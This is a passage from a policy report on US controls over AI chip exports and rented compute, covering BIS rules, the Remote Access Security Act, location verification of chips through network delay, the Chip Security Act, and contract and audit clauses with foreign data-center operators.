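For most of this period, BIS treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. When a company asked about renting out capacity for storing data or running set programs on a customer's data, BIS answered that providing computational capacity is not subject to the export regulations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009, as restated in Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). BIS also decided in 2009 that the provider isn't the exporter if a customer uses rented machines to create controlled technology and then downloads it.

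Two more opinions extended this reasoning, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In 2011 BIS decided that a provider needs no license for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data on its network. In 2014 it decided that letting people use cloud software without downloading it isn't an export of the software. Each opinion answered one company's question, and BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

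The opinions made sense for storage and office software. They became awkward after October 2022, when BIS stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but not from renting them. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise its total computing power by about 60%. That implies China has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own (670,000 ÷ 0.6). These estimates are rough, but individual deals are large enough to make the total believable. Tan reports that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider.

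#### The proposal of January 2024

The first serious attempt at customer checks came from worries about hacking. In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify their foreign customers. The companies and resellers would have collected names, addresses, payment sources, contact details and network addresses, and established who ultimately owned each account. They would also have told BIS when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

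BIS took comments until late April 2024 but issued no final rule before the Biden administration left office. President Trump then revoked the AI executive order that was the basis for the training reports. Even if finalized, the proposal would have missed much of the problem described in this section, because a Malaysian or Emirati operator running its own chips is neither an American provider nor a reseller for one.

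Academic proposals from the same period aimed to help governments notice dangerous AI development by anyone, not only by Chinese companies. Ownership checks can't do that, since a reckless developer may have reputable shareholders. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for a KYC scheme covering customers who rent enough computing power to train frontier models, with a threshold that the government would adjust over time. In a 2024 paper, Heim and other colleagues proposed that compute providers secure the models on their machines, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules against them.

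#### The guidance of May 2025

On the day BIS announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, it also published guidance for companies that sell chips to cloud providers. Under the guidance, sellers might need a license if they knew that a provider would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS also listed warning signs of diversion, such as a data center that can't show it has the power and cooling for the chips it is ordering.

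The guidance made suppliers responsible for asking questions, but it applied only to a narrow set of purposes. A Chinese company could still legally train a commercial chatbot in Johor. In May 2026, Tan still described such rentals as "perfectly legal", even in data centers inside the United States.

#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over rented computing power by letting it require licenses for remote access, as it does for exports. The House passed a version in September 2024 that stalled in the Senate, then passed a revised one in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Latham & Watkins reported in March that the bill was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee, and no Senate vote had been reported by early December.

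The House bill covers a foreign person's remote access to a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. It applies to access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Negligence is a lower bar than the "knowledge" that BIS must show under its own rules, so an operator that honestly believed its customer could be liable if its customer check was sloppy.

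The Senate version covers only users connected with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and only rented infrastructure, where the customer gets bare machines. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms, where the provider runs the machines and supplies the tools, because customers can train models on those too. The House text seems to also cover finished software. That could let BIS control who uses an American AI model over the internet, a much larger power than the one its sponsors mostly discuss.

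### The certifications for H200 sales to China

While Congress debated renting computing power, BIS wrote customer-check conditions into its January 2026 rule on selling H200-class chips to China. The exporter must describe the buyer's KYC procedures and physical security to BIS, and confirm that no military, military-intelligence or blacklisted user will get remote access. Exporters that can't meet these conditions face a presumption of denial, meaning BIS will refuse unless persuaded otherwise.

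If the buyer rents the chips out, the exporter must also verify that nobody may transfer the weights of models trained on them to an end user the license doesn't name unless BIS agrees, and that barred parties may not get remote access to the trained algorithms. This may be the strictest published American condition on model weights still in force, and it applies to chips going to China rather than to the Gulf.

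The rule requires independent testing of the chips but not of the buyer's KYC procedures. An American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test chips from every shipment to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The buyer describes its KYC procedures to the exporter, who passes the description on to BIS, and BIS "will routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts by whatever methods it thinks fit. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year and estimated 29.7 minutes of paperwork for each, which is enough time to attach a description of the buyer's customer checks but too little to find out whether they work.

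The January rule is stricter for Chinese companies operating abroad than for those in China. A buyer in China gets case-by-case review for an H200, while a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial for the same chip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes that month's events as mixed signals, with Washington reopening sales to China just as Congress moved to restrict remote access.

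### The remote-access control of November 2026

Section 744.24 of BIS's regulations restricts the renting of computing power by controlling exports of the chips. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a chip is going to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from Group D:5 or Macau. Renting out computing power is still not an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position considerably without overturning it.

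BIS controls exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so a chip that an American company buys and keeps in Virginia appears to fall outside the section even if Alibaba rents it. The Remote Access Security Act would cover that case.

#### The threshold in H100s

At 15,800 TPP each, the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or 300 of the newer chips at 40,000 TPP. To see what a customer could do with that much, convert it back into speed. TPP is TFLOPS times bit length, so at 16 bits

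12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 TFLOPS = 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the threshold would need

10²⁵ ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 154 days

Real training runs reach well under half of peak speed, so the job would take about a year or more. A developer competing at the frontier would want many times that capacity, which suggests BIS set the number well below what frontier training needs. BIS also wanted to limit the running of advanced models, which takes fewer chips than training them.

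Known deals far exceed the threshold. Tan cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. At 40,000 TPP each, those chips total 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. At the same TPP per chip, Tencent's 15,000 chips would total about 50 times the threshold.

#### Linked data centers and later changes of use

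BIS counts linked data centers together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Whether two buildings meet that description depends on the operator's network configuration, which its engineers will know but a visiting official probably won't. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main subjects of public comment.

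The control continues after the sale. If a data center later begins serving Chinese companies above the threshold, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must get a license. So a Malaysian operator that bought its servers for a local bank and rents them to a Chinese AI company a year later needs American permission, even if it bought the servers secondhand and has never dealt with an American firm. BIS can require this because its definition of an in-country transfer includes a change of end use.

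Section 744.24 also sets no minimum for American content. Under the general rules, a foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American parts can fall outside BIS's jurisdiction, but that exception does not apply under Section 744.24 to a server built abroad around an American AI chip.

#### Recommender systems and existing customers

Because the rules exclude commercial recommender systems, which BIS says don't pose the same threat, enforcement depends on what the chips are used for. ByteDance owns TikTok, whose feed is a recommender system, and according to Tan it has also trained large language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It could rent the same kind of chip for both. An operator can't tell which is running without looking at workloads, and cloud providers have promised customers they don't do that.

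Existing providers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, and BIS will consider each application on its merits. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the planned capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years, so an operator whose application fails may have to choose between breaking such a contract and losing future chips. Operators whose contracts let them exit if the law changes are in a much better position.

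### What an outsider could prove

The duty not to serve Chinese companies above the threshold is fairly clear, because outsiders can use evidence to dispute whether the threshold was crossed or where a company is headquartered. It is also a better test than checking names against the Entity List, because it covers unlisted subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is Chinese. The duty to investigate is vaguer. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells data centers, foundries and exporters to perform "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership and control, but two operators could do very different amounts of work and both call it robust.

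Detection depends almost entirely on the operator. It has the contracts, the invoices and the logs, and it loses revenue if it finds a problem. When an American cloud company does the checking, BIS can demand its records and penalize the parent. When operator and customer are both foreign, the checker has a checker only if one of these parties steps in:

- The chip supplier can refuse to sell until it has seen the operator's customer list. Its own liability for "knowledge" gives it a reason to ask.
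- BIS can make the list a condition where the operator needs a license, as it did in January for China. It has that chance in Malaysia but usually not in India.
- The host state can inspect, if its law lets it and it wants to.
- Lenders and American tenants can demand an outside audit.

None of the outside parties that could check an operator's customers sees those customers directly. The chip supplier is the most promising of them, at least while operators still want more chips, but it also profits from the sale. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes Nvidia's limit on Chinese business as a share of revenue. An accountant can check compliance with that limit, but only after someone has correctly identified which customers are Chinese.

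BIS can act against the exporter and cut off the operator's supply, but its authority has a possible weakness in court or in a negotiation. An operator contesting a penalty would surely quote Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, who argued for the bill by saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" in these cases. BIS would reply that it is licensing the chip's end use, which existing law allows, and that seems a reasonable reading.

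Whether the fourth condition is met, that the sanction must outweigh the gain, depends on how large the customer is. Tencent's deal is worth $80,000 a chip ($1.2 billion ÷ 15,000). Suppose an operator made a profit of $300 million on a contract that size, a quarter of its value, and thought that BIS had a 20% chance of both detecting an unlicensed deal and acting on it. The sanction would have to cost the operator more than $1.5 billion to deter it. Losing all future American chips might cost a growing operator that much. For a contract of 300 chips at the same price, the profit would be $6 million and the sanction would have to exceed $30 million, which is much easier to threaten.

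### Privacy and bank secrecy in the host state

An operator that receives an American request for customer records may say that local law forbids it to answer. This will sometimes be true, but data protection laws generally protect people, not companies, so they are less of an obstacle to disclosing the facts that matter most. A corporate customer's name, its parent's location and the number of chips it rents are mostly not personal data. The names of its directors and individual shareholders are personal data, and so are login records that identify employees.

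Under the EU's data protection law, a foreign authority's demand doesn't by itself justify sending personal data abroad. European operators may therefore have to route such requests through a treaty or find another legal ground.

Bank secrecy laws in Singapore and Malaysia restrict, with exceptions, what banks may disclose about their customers. These laws apply only to banks, so a data center is free to record who paid its invoices. They become a problem when an investigator wants to know who funded the payer, because that request generally has to go through the local authorities, which is slow.

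Chinese law may be the hardest barrier. China's Data Security Law forbids organizations to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. A customer's Chinese parent company could cite it when an operator asks for documents to pass on to BIS. The operator can still refuse the customer, since it has no obligation to rent to a company that won't provide them.

Most of these conflicts are easier to settle before the chips arrive. If a contract makes the customer consent to disclosure, and the license requires the operator to have that consent, a later request covers only what everybody already agreed to. The January rule works roughly this way, because BIS gets the list of remote users with the application. Under section 744.24, an operator that needs no license at the outset gives BIS no list, and any request comes after suspicion has arisen, when the operator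 and its customer have the most reason to resist.

### The objections and the replies

Operators complain mainly about cost. They reacted similarly to Nvidia's revenue limit, and Udinmwen quotes the complaint that it "will definitely hurt business". Tan expects the burden of vetting users to fall on cloud providers, raising their expenses, reducing their revenue, and perhaps pushing foreign-owned data centers toward Chinese chips. Tan responds to this last concern that Chinese suppliers currently have too few chips to export, though this may not last. The threshold also reduces the burden, because an operator with 50 customers renting a few dozen chips each has much less to investigate than one with a single customer renting 2,000.

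BIS also has too few officials. Tan cites Government Accountability Office assessments that found the agency short of staff for hardware controls alone. He proposes that BIS concentrate on blacklisted companies and their affiliates, audit customers when they pass a set amount of computing power, and review licenses only for clusters big enough to train frontier models. BIS took up the idea of a threshold in November but set it well below frontier scale. That threshold covers more customers than Tan's plan would, so the same small staff has more applications to read.

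Former officials have worried about controls that are too broad, as Saif Khan did over the March 2026 draft. That objection is weaker against section 744.24, which applies worldwide but only to data centers serving companies from a short list of countries. Under the Biden administration, BIS could have attached limits on renting out the chips to its export licenses but generally didn't. Tan attributes this to a judgment that remote access was not yet an urgent threat.

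There were three arguments for waiting to cut off cloud access. Washington can use this measure only once. It invites retaliation, as in 2025, when Beijing restricted rare earth exports after the United States extended its controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries. And renting machines to Chinese developers can let American intelligence agencies see what those developers are doing. Supporters of control reply that the rented computing power was already training China's best models, so waiting had a downside too. The intelligence argument is also weaker for foreign operators than for American ones. The surveillance law that Tan cites lets the government collect from US providers, so a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor would give the agencies much less information.

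Host governments object to American law reaching into their data centers and costing them customers. BIS has answered by warning that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export system. Such threats could persuade a government to start asking operators about their tenants, but they could also sour relations with the officials whose company registers and inspectors BIS needs to identify those tenants.

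## On-chip mechanisms and location verification

Customer checks depend on what an operator knows and is willing to share, but some evidence could come from the chips instead. An on-chip mechanism is a function in a chip's hardware or firmware (the software built into a device) that reports on, or limits, how or where the chip is used. The most developed ones are for location verification, which means checking that a chip is at its authorized location. An inspector can do this in person, but repeating the check is cheaper with a signal from the chip.

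### What a chip could report or limit

Most of the proposals build on a secret key that manufacturers already store in each advanced AI chip. The chip signs messages with this key, so a distant computer can tell which chip it is dealing with. This is a form of remote attestation, in which a device proves something about itself to an outside party. The signed messages could also report the chip's location, what software it has loaded or how much work it has done. Some proposals would go further and make the chip slow down or stop.

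| Function | Available now | Demonstrated or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Report location | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software | A demonstration on H100s; servers that confirm each other's presence |
| Attest to identity and software | Signed proof of which chip is answering | Reliable proof of what a chip is processing |
| Meter use | Performance monitoring for the chips' owner | Usage figures that an outsider could trust |
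| Limit use | No location lock; Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch | Slowing or disabling a chip outside its permitted area |

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists all but the last of these as unsolved research questions, along with how to keep such mechanisms from becoming tools of broad surveillance and how to make them efficient enough for large clusters. Location verification has advanced fastest since then, probably because a location check doesn't need to reveal anything about the customer's work.

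Limiting use is the only function that would itself enforce a rule. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper that much of the later work builds on, describes how regulators might one day disable a chip whose location they couldn't verify, or slow its data exchange with other chips until the owner explained. That would push the chance that someone acts on a detected breach (*a* in the earlier inequality) close to 1, because Washington wouldn't need a court or the host state's police. A host state whose ministries run on American chips has reason to dislike the idea, since Washington could disable or slow those chips too.

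### How a round trip limits the distance

GPS would be the natural way to locate a chip, but its signals often can't get through data center walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative measures delay:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a signed challenge.
2. The chip signs an answer with its own key and sends it back.
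3. The server checks the signature and reads the elapsed time from its own clock, so nobody has to trust the chip's clock.
4. Half the round-trip time, multiplied by the speed of light, gives the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

Suppose a server in Johor gets its answer after 10 milliseconds. The signal had 5 milliseconds to travel each way, and light covers 300,000 km in a second:

300,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,500 km

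Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is more than 1,900 km from Johor, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland.

The response time sets only an upper limit on the chip's distance. Slow networks and signing time make the chip look farther away than it is. If signing took 4 milliseconds, the limit would grow by 600 km. A slow reply is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of smuggling. In an IAPS example, a message from Seoul took about as long to reach Shanghai and return as it did for Bratislava, which is roughly nine times farther away.

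A 10-millisecond response also can't rule out most of Southeast Asia. The circle around Johor includes Bangkok and Jakarta, and moving servers to either city would be a reexport. Even a 1-millisecond response only places a server within 150 km, which isn't precise enough to tell Johor from Singapore.

The nearest part of China is about 2,400 km from Abu Dhabi, so an answer within 16 milliseconds rules China out. But Iran, which is under an American arms embargo, is only about 240 km away across the Gulf, and ruling it out requires an answer within 1.6 milliseconds. With a limit that short, the signing time could determine whether the check works at all.

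IAPS works through an example with network data for Japan, assuming the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A message from a Tokyo data center takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach it. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel at about 200,000 km a second, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which makes a location in China implausible. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 km away. Regulators couldn't rule out China in that case and would investigate further.

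The 933 km figure assumes the signal travels through fiber. IAPS also discusses the stricter assumption that it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The Tokyo chip could then be up to 1,400 km from Osaka, which doesn't rule out Shanghai, about 1,360 km away. A landmark server in Tokyo would solve the problem, which is why the system needs more servers close to countries under embargo than elsewhere.

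IAPS estimated in 2024 that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that the scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the institute now expects 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is roughly what Tencent agreed to pay for the use of 156 chips in its Japanese deal, so the cost is small compared with the value of what the system would monitor.

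IAPS expects that a sophisticated adversary could falsify the measurements, but compares the method to a spam filter, which is worth having because it stops unsophisticated attempts. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* addresses the related risk that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and proposes recognizing chips by their hardware characteristics instead.

### From the demonstration to Fleet Intelligence

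Researchers have publicly demonstrated the delay method on Nvidia's H100. They used ordinary servers rented from Google's cloud as landmarks, which suggests that existing data centers could host the landmark network. Transformer's account gives no accuracy figure, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the prototype rudimentary. IAPS estimated that delay methods in general are accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the network. The demonstration shows that a chip can respond as the method requires, but it isn't evidence that the method works when the chip's owner doesn't cooperate.

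Nvidia built its own location verification software in 2025. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described an optional update, which Nvidia had demonstrated privately, that could indicate which country a chip was in. The released tool, Fleet Intelligence, estimates location from server status data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). AMD has received less attention, though IAPS noted that AMD's chips already contain security modules that could probably verify location after a firmware update.

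On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neocloud" providers outside the United States. These are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. By then, the tool covered more than 100,000 data center chips, a fifth of what the UAE could import in one year under its reported quota. That number doesn't show how many chips, if any, turned out to be in the wrong place.

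The requirement would cover companies like Megaspeed but not buyers that aren't cloud companies. It's unclear whether Nvidia counts state-backed firms such as Humain and G42's Core42 as neoclouds. The passage on Fleet Intelligence in Nvidia's announcement mentions no start date or penalty, but Nvidia can penalize a provider that refuses by ending sales to it.

Who controls the location records matters as much as how location is measured. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia's system relies on servers that Nvidia runs, and the customer provides the results when BIS audits the customer. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends instead that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends that a single body keep a record of where each chip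 should be, even after the chip changes hands.

That second recommendation addresses a weakness of all delay checks. A chip responds only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so these checks can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. A chip that never responds could be as informative as one that responds from the wrong place, but only if someone has a list of the chips that should be responding. Malaysia, for example, has no such list.

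### The Chip Security Act

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's own policy, and Nvidia can change it. The Chip Security Act would make location verification a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster then introduced a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42–0 in March 2026.

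The text has loosened as it moved. The version that the House Rules Committee (2025) received in August 2025 required every exported chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification". The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding to the House's annual defense bill in June requires something broader, a mechanism that allows reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". That means a country under a US arms embargo, or another that the Commerce Secretary names. The Secretary could accept any of these:

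- periodic audits or inventories where the chips are (the subject of the next section);
- periodic statements, from a company headquartered in the United States or another entity the Secretary considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
- delay checks through a landmark server;
- other methods that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

An American company can use the statements only if it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. Google would probably qualify for its own servers in Visakhapatnam. But if G42 owns the servers at Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle could certify how they run them but perhaps not how G42 eventually disposes of them. CAIS Action Fund's series of explainers on the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, points out that the option for audits helps with sites that aren't connected to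 outside networks. The underground sites that the UAE was considering for military data may well be among these.

The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law:

| Time | What the Commerce Secretary must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Begin assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
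| 1 year | Issue the final rule and begin requiring the mechanisms |
| 2 years, then yearly for three more | Assess whether to strengthen them |

If Congress passed the act in December 2026, the requirement would start about eight months after G42's approval runs out. It would apply to covered chips going to any foreign country, whether or not the buyer needs a license. That would be a real change for India, where most buyers don't need one. But the Secretary could set different requirements by region and by company, so India might get only light ones. The requirement appears not to cover chips already installed unless someone moves them or transfers them to a new user.

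The act would also let the Secretary keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and demand that information from anyone in the supply chain. This may be its most useful part, since the record would make it possible to notice chips that stop reporting their location. The reporting requirement is probably its weakest part, because under the June text the final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a check fails. An operator might therefore learn that a chip had vanished and have no specific duty under the act to report it.

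The Secretary can waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if existing powers can't deal with the spread of foreign chips that lack such mechanisms. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. The Secretary may also recommend looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms. That could appeal to Singapore, which wants "trusted access" for its companies.

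A week before the House passed its defense bill on July 22, several people expected the Senate bill's managers to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). By mid-November, lawmakers were still only considering the addition. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a set of chip bills that committee members wanted in the year-end defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not yet enacted the Chip Security Act.

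### Whether it is feasible

In July 2025, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before any legislation. In March 2026, the association described them as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gave a different account to MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put that in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. Its decision two weeks later to require foreign cloud companies to use the software largely settles the question for its own recent chips, but less so for older chips, other manufacturers' chips and owners who don't want to cooperate.

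Nvidia's position on chip diversion has also changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. On December 3, 2026, he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

CSET's researchers take a middle position that seems about right. They expect location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, and they prefer delay checks combined with physical inspections to the alternatives. But they think the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. They would let companies try different methods before BIS decided whether to mandate one, which is close to what the June text allows.

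### The backdoor dispute

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. Schneier (2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had "revealed" location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's products (*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, or kill switches, which let someone disable it remotely. It also argued that both were bad ideas.

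In a delay check, the chip answers a challenge from a server. The response reveals the chip's identity and rough distance from the server, but nothing about the data the chip is processing. IAPS stresses, correctly, that the method wouldn't allow invasive, one-sided monitoring, because it gives owners a way to prove a claim about their own chips.

The suspicion has some basis, though, since the same IAPS paper discusses disabling chips that fail the check. A buyer in Riyadh might accept today's location check and still worry about the next firmware update. That worry costs Nvidia sales even if no one builds a kill switch, and it gives Chinese chipmakers an argument with foreign customers.

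Supporters answer by citing the bill's text. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it, says that the act explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June text is narrower, providing only that nothing in the act may be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. It also rules out reading the act as a mandate for physical changes to chips. Another clause leaves the Secretary's other powers under export law untouched. A later administration therefore couldn't cite this act as an order to install kill switches, but the act wouldn't stop it from seeking that authority elsewhere. An outright ban on such mechanisms would reassure foreign buyers more.

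Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Transformer, argued in 2025 that location checks make sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this concern might not last. Since then, Washington has opened a route for H200 sales to China but also tightened its rules on remote access, so the evidence on whether the concern has lasted is mixed.

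### What location leaves out

A location check can't show who is logged in or what they are training. At the December hearing, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). All of those chips could pass a location check, as could the rented chips in the INF Tech, Tencent and Speedmatrix cases.

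Critics reject location verification altogether because a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary tied to China. The example shows that location is insufficient, but not that it is useless. Smuggling and renting are separate routes to the same computing power, and closing one increases demand for the other and makes it more expensive.

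The tools for the other route are mostly off-chip. Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that governments and companies could introduce within about a year. For location, they rate the delay method as highly effective and not invasive. To verify users and uses, they propose better customer checks, comparisons between a customer's stated purpose and its line of business, and audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide and to whom, all of which rely on records and people.

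Attestation and metering might eventually prove what a chip is running. An operator could then show that a Chinese customer's cluster was running an exempt recommender system, and a developer could show outsiders something about a training run covered by its safety commitments. Neither is possible at scale yet. One difficulty is that the protected areas of a chip, which make its attestations trustworthy, also hide a customer's data from the operator. Tenants want that protection and cloud companies sell it to them, so for now these protected areas can leave the operator knowing less.

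## Contract terms, audits and inspections

Chips cannot yet produce proof of what they are running, so the evidence of their use is in the operators' records and the data centers themselves. A contract can give a business partner or an auditor the right to see that evidence. A government can also send inspectors if the host state admits them.

### From license condition to contract clause

BIS can attach conditions to an export license, and its rules make the license holder responsible for telling the other parties which conditions apply to them. The holder is usually an exporter, such as a server maker in California, which won't be on site if someone breaks a condition. So the exporter writes the condition into its sales contract, the buyer repeats it in its contract with the operator, and the operator repeats it in each rental agreement, a practice lawyers call flowing a term down.

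Suppose a license bars companies with a Chinese parent from using the chips remotely. If the operator leaves this restriction out of its agreement with a French AI developer, the developer can sublet to such a company without breaching the agreement. BIS may still have a case against someone, since the chips remain under its jurisdiction wherever they are, but it would have to show what that person knew. A signed clause makes this much easier, because a developer that agreed to the restriction can hardly claim it was unaware of it.

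The clauses below are illustrations, worded so that an outsider could tell whether someone had broken them.

| Clause | Wording that an outsider could test | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted users | No tenant or subtenant whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country | The operator, if it checks |
| Audit | An auditor chosen by the seller may count chips and read customer records on ten days' notice | The auditor |
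| Reporting | A monthly list of chips by serial number, and of tenants above a set size | Whoever receives the list |
| Separation | Only named, screened staff may enter the halls or hold administrator accounts, and the controlled machines have their own network | The operator's security staff, or an auditor |
| Termination | The operator may cut off a tenant, and the seller may stop deliveries and support, within days of a breach | The party that holds the right |

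The audit clause probably matters most, because without it the seller has to rely on what the operator reports about itself. Contract rights normally belong only to the parties, so BIS can't invoke an audit clause between Nvidia and a Malaysian operator unless the contract says so. But BIS can ask Nvidia for its records, as it did in the Megaspeed case described below. It can therefore learn about a foreign site through an American supplier that has audit rights and uses them.

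Separation protects model weights as well as chips. An employee with an administrator account may be able to copy a tenant's files or open an account for someone else without physical access to a server. Limiting such accounts to a small, screened group reduces that risk, but it is expensive and can conflict with a host state's wish to have its own citizens run the site.

Termination clauses are awkward to use because an operator that cuts off a large tenant loses that tenant's rent, and a chip seller that cuts off an operator loses future orders. Ending the contract also doesn't recover chips already sold, because the buyer owns them.

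Buyers who don't need a license, including most in India, have only the security terms that the seller, lender or main tenant asks for.

### The Microsoft and G42 agreement

An assurance agreement is a binding set of promises to a government on which approval of a deal depends. The fullest public example dates from April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft (2024) said that a binding agreement, the first of its kind, gave assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Although it is called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, it is between G42 and Microsoft. In a November 2025 account of its spending in the UAE, Microsoft described it as a framework "between two private companies", developed in close consultation with both governments.

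Under the agreement, both companies must meet or exceed US standards in several areas:

- cybersecurity and physical security;
- export controls and technology transfer;
- data protection and responsible AI;
- know-your-customer practices.

How much a promise to meet American standards requires varies a lot by area. US export law is detailed, so an arbitrator could decide whether G42 had met it. The United States has no general legal standard for responsible AI, so the promise means little in that area unless the agreement names a particular document. The companies haven't published the agreement.

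Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. This deals with part of the cross-border problem, because a 1958 United Nations convention requires courts in most countries, including the UAE, to recognize foreign arbitration awards. Microsoft could therefore pursue G42's assets in many countries without winning its case in an Emirati court.

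But arbitration starts only if Microsoft chooses to start it, and Microsoft has a lot at stake in the UAE. By its own figures, it was to have spent just over $7.3 billion there by the end of 2025, including the stake in G42, and it plans to spend another $7.9 billion by the end of 2029. It also depends on Khazna for most of its buildings there, and Smith, its president, took a seat on G42's board. These ties help Microsoft notice a breach, since it has staff on site and Smith sees board papers, but they also give it reasons to settle any breach quietly. Any arbitration would usually be confidential too.

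The US government apparently can't start an arbitration because it isn't a party. Its power over the arrangement came from Microsoft's need for export licenses. Microsoft says it got licenses under the Biden administration largely because of its work to meet their cybersecurity, national security and other technology conditions. It says the licenses it received in September 2025 were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards". Outsiders can't judge how stringent the conditions are without seeing them.

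The numbers are more informative. The Biden-era licenses let Microsoft build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips in the UAE, and the September licenses added the equivalent of 60,400 more, in the form of GB300s. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000. If Microsoft converted by TPP, the second batch comes to

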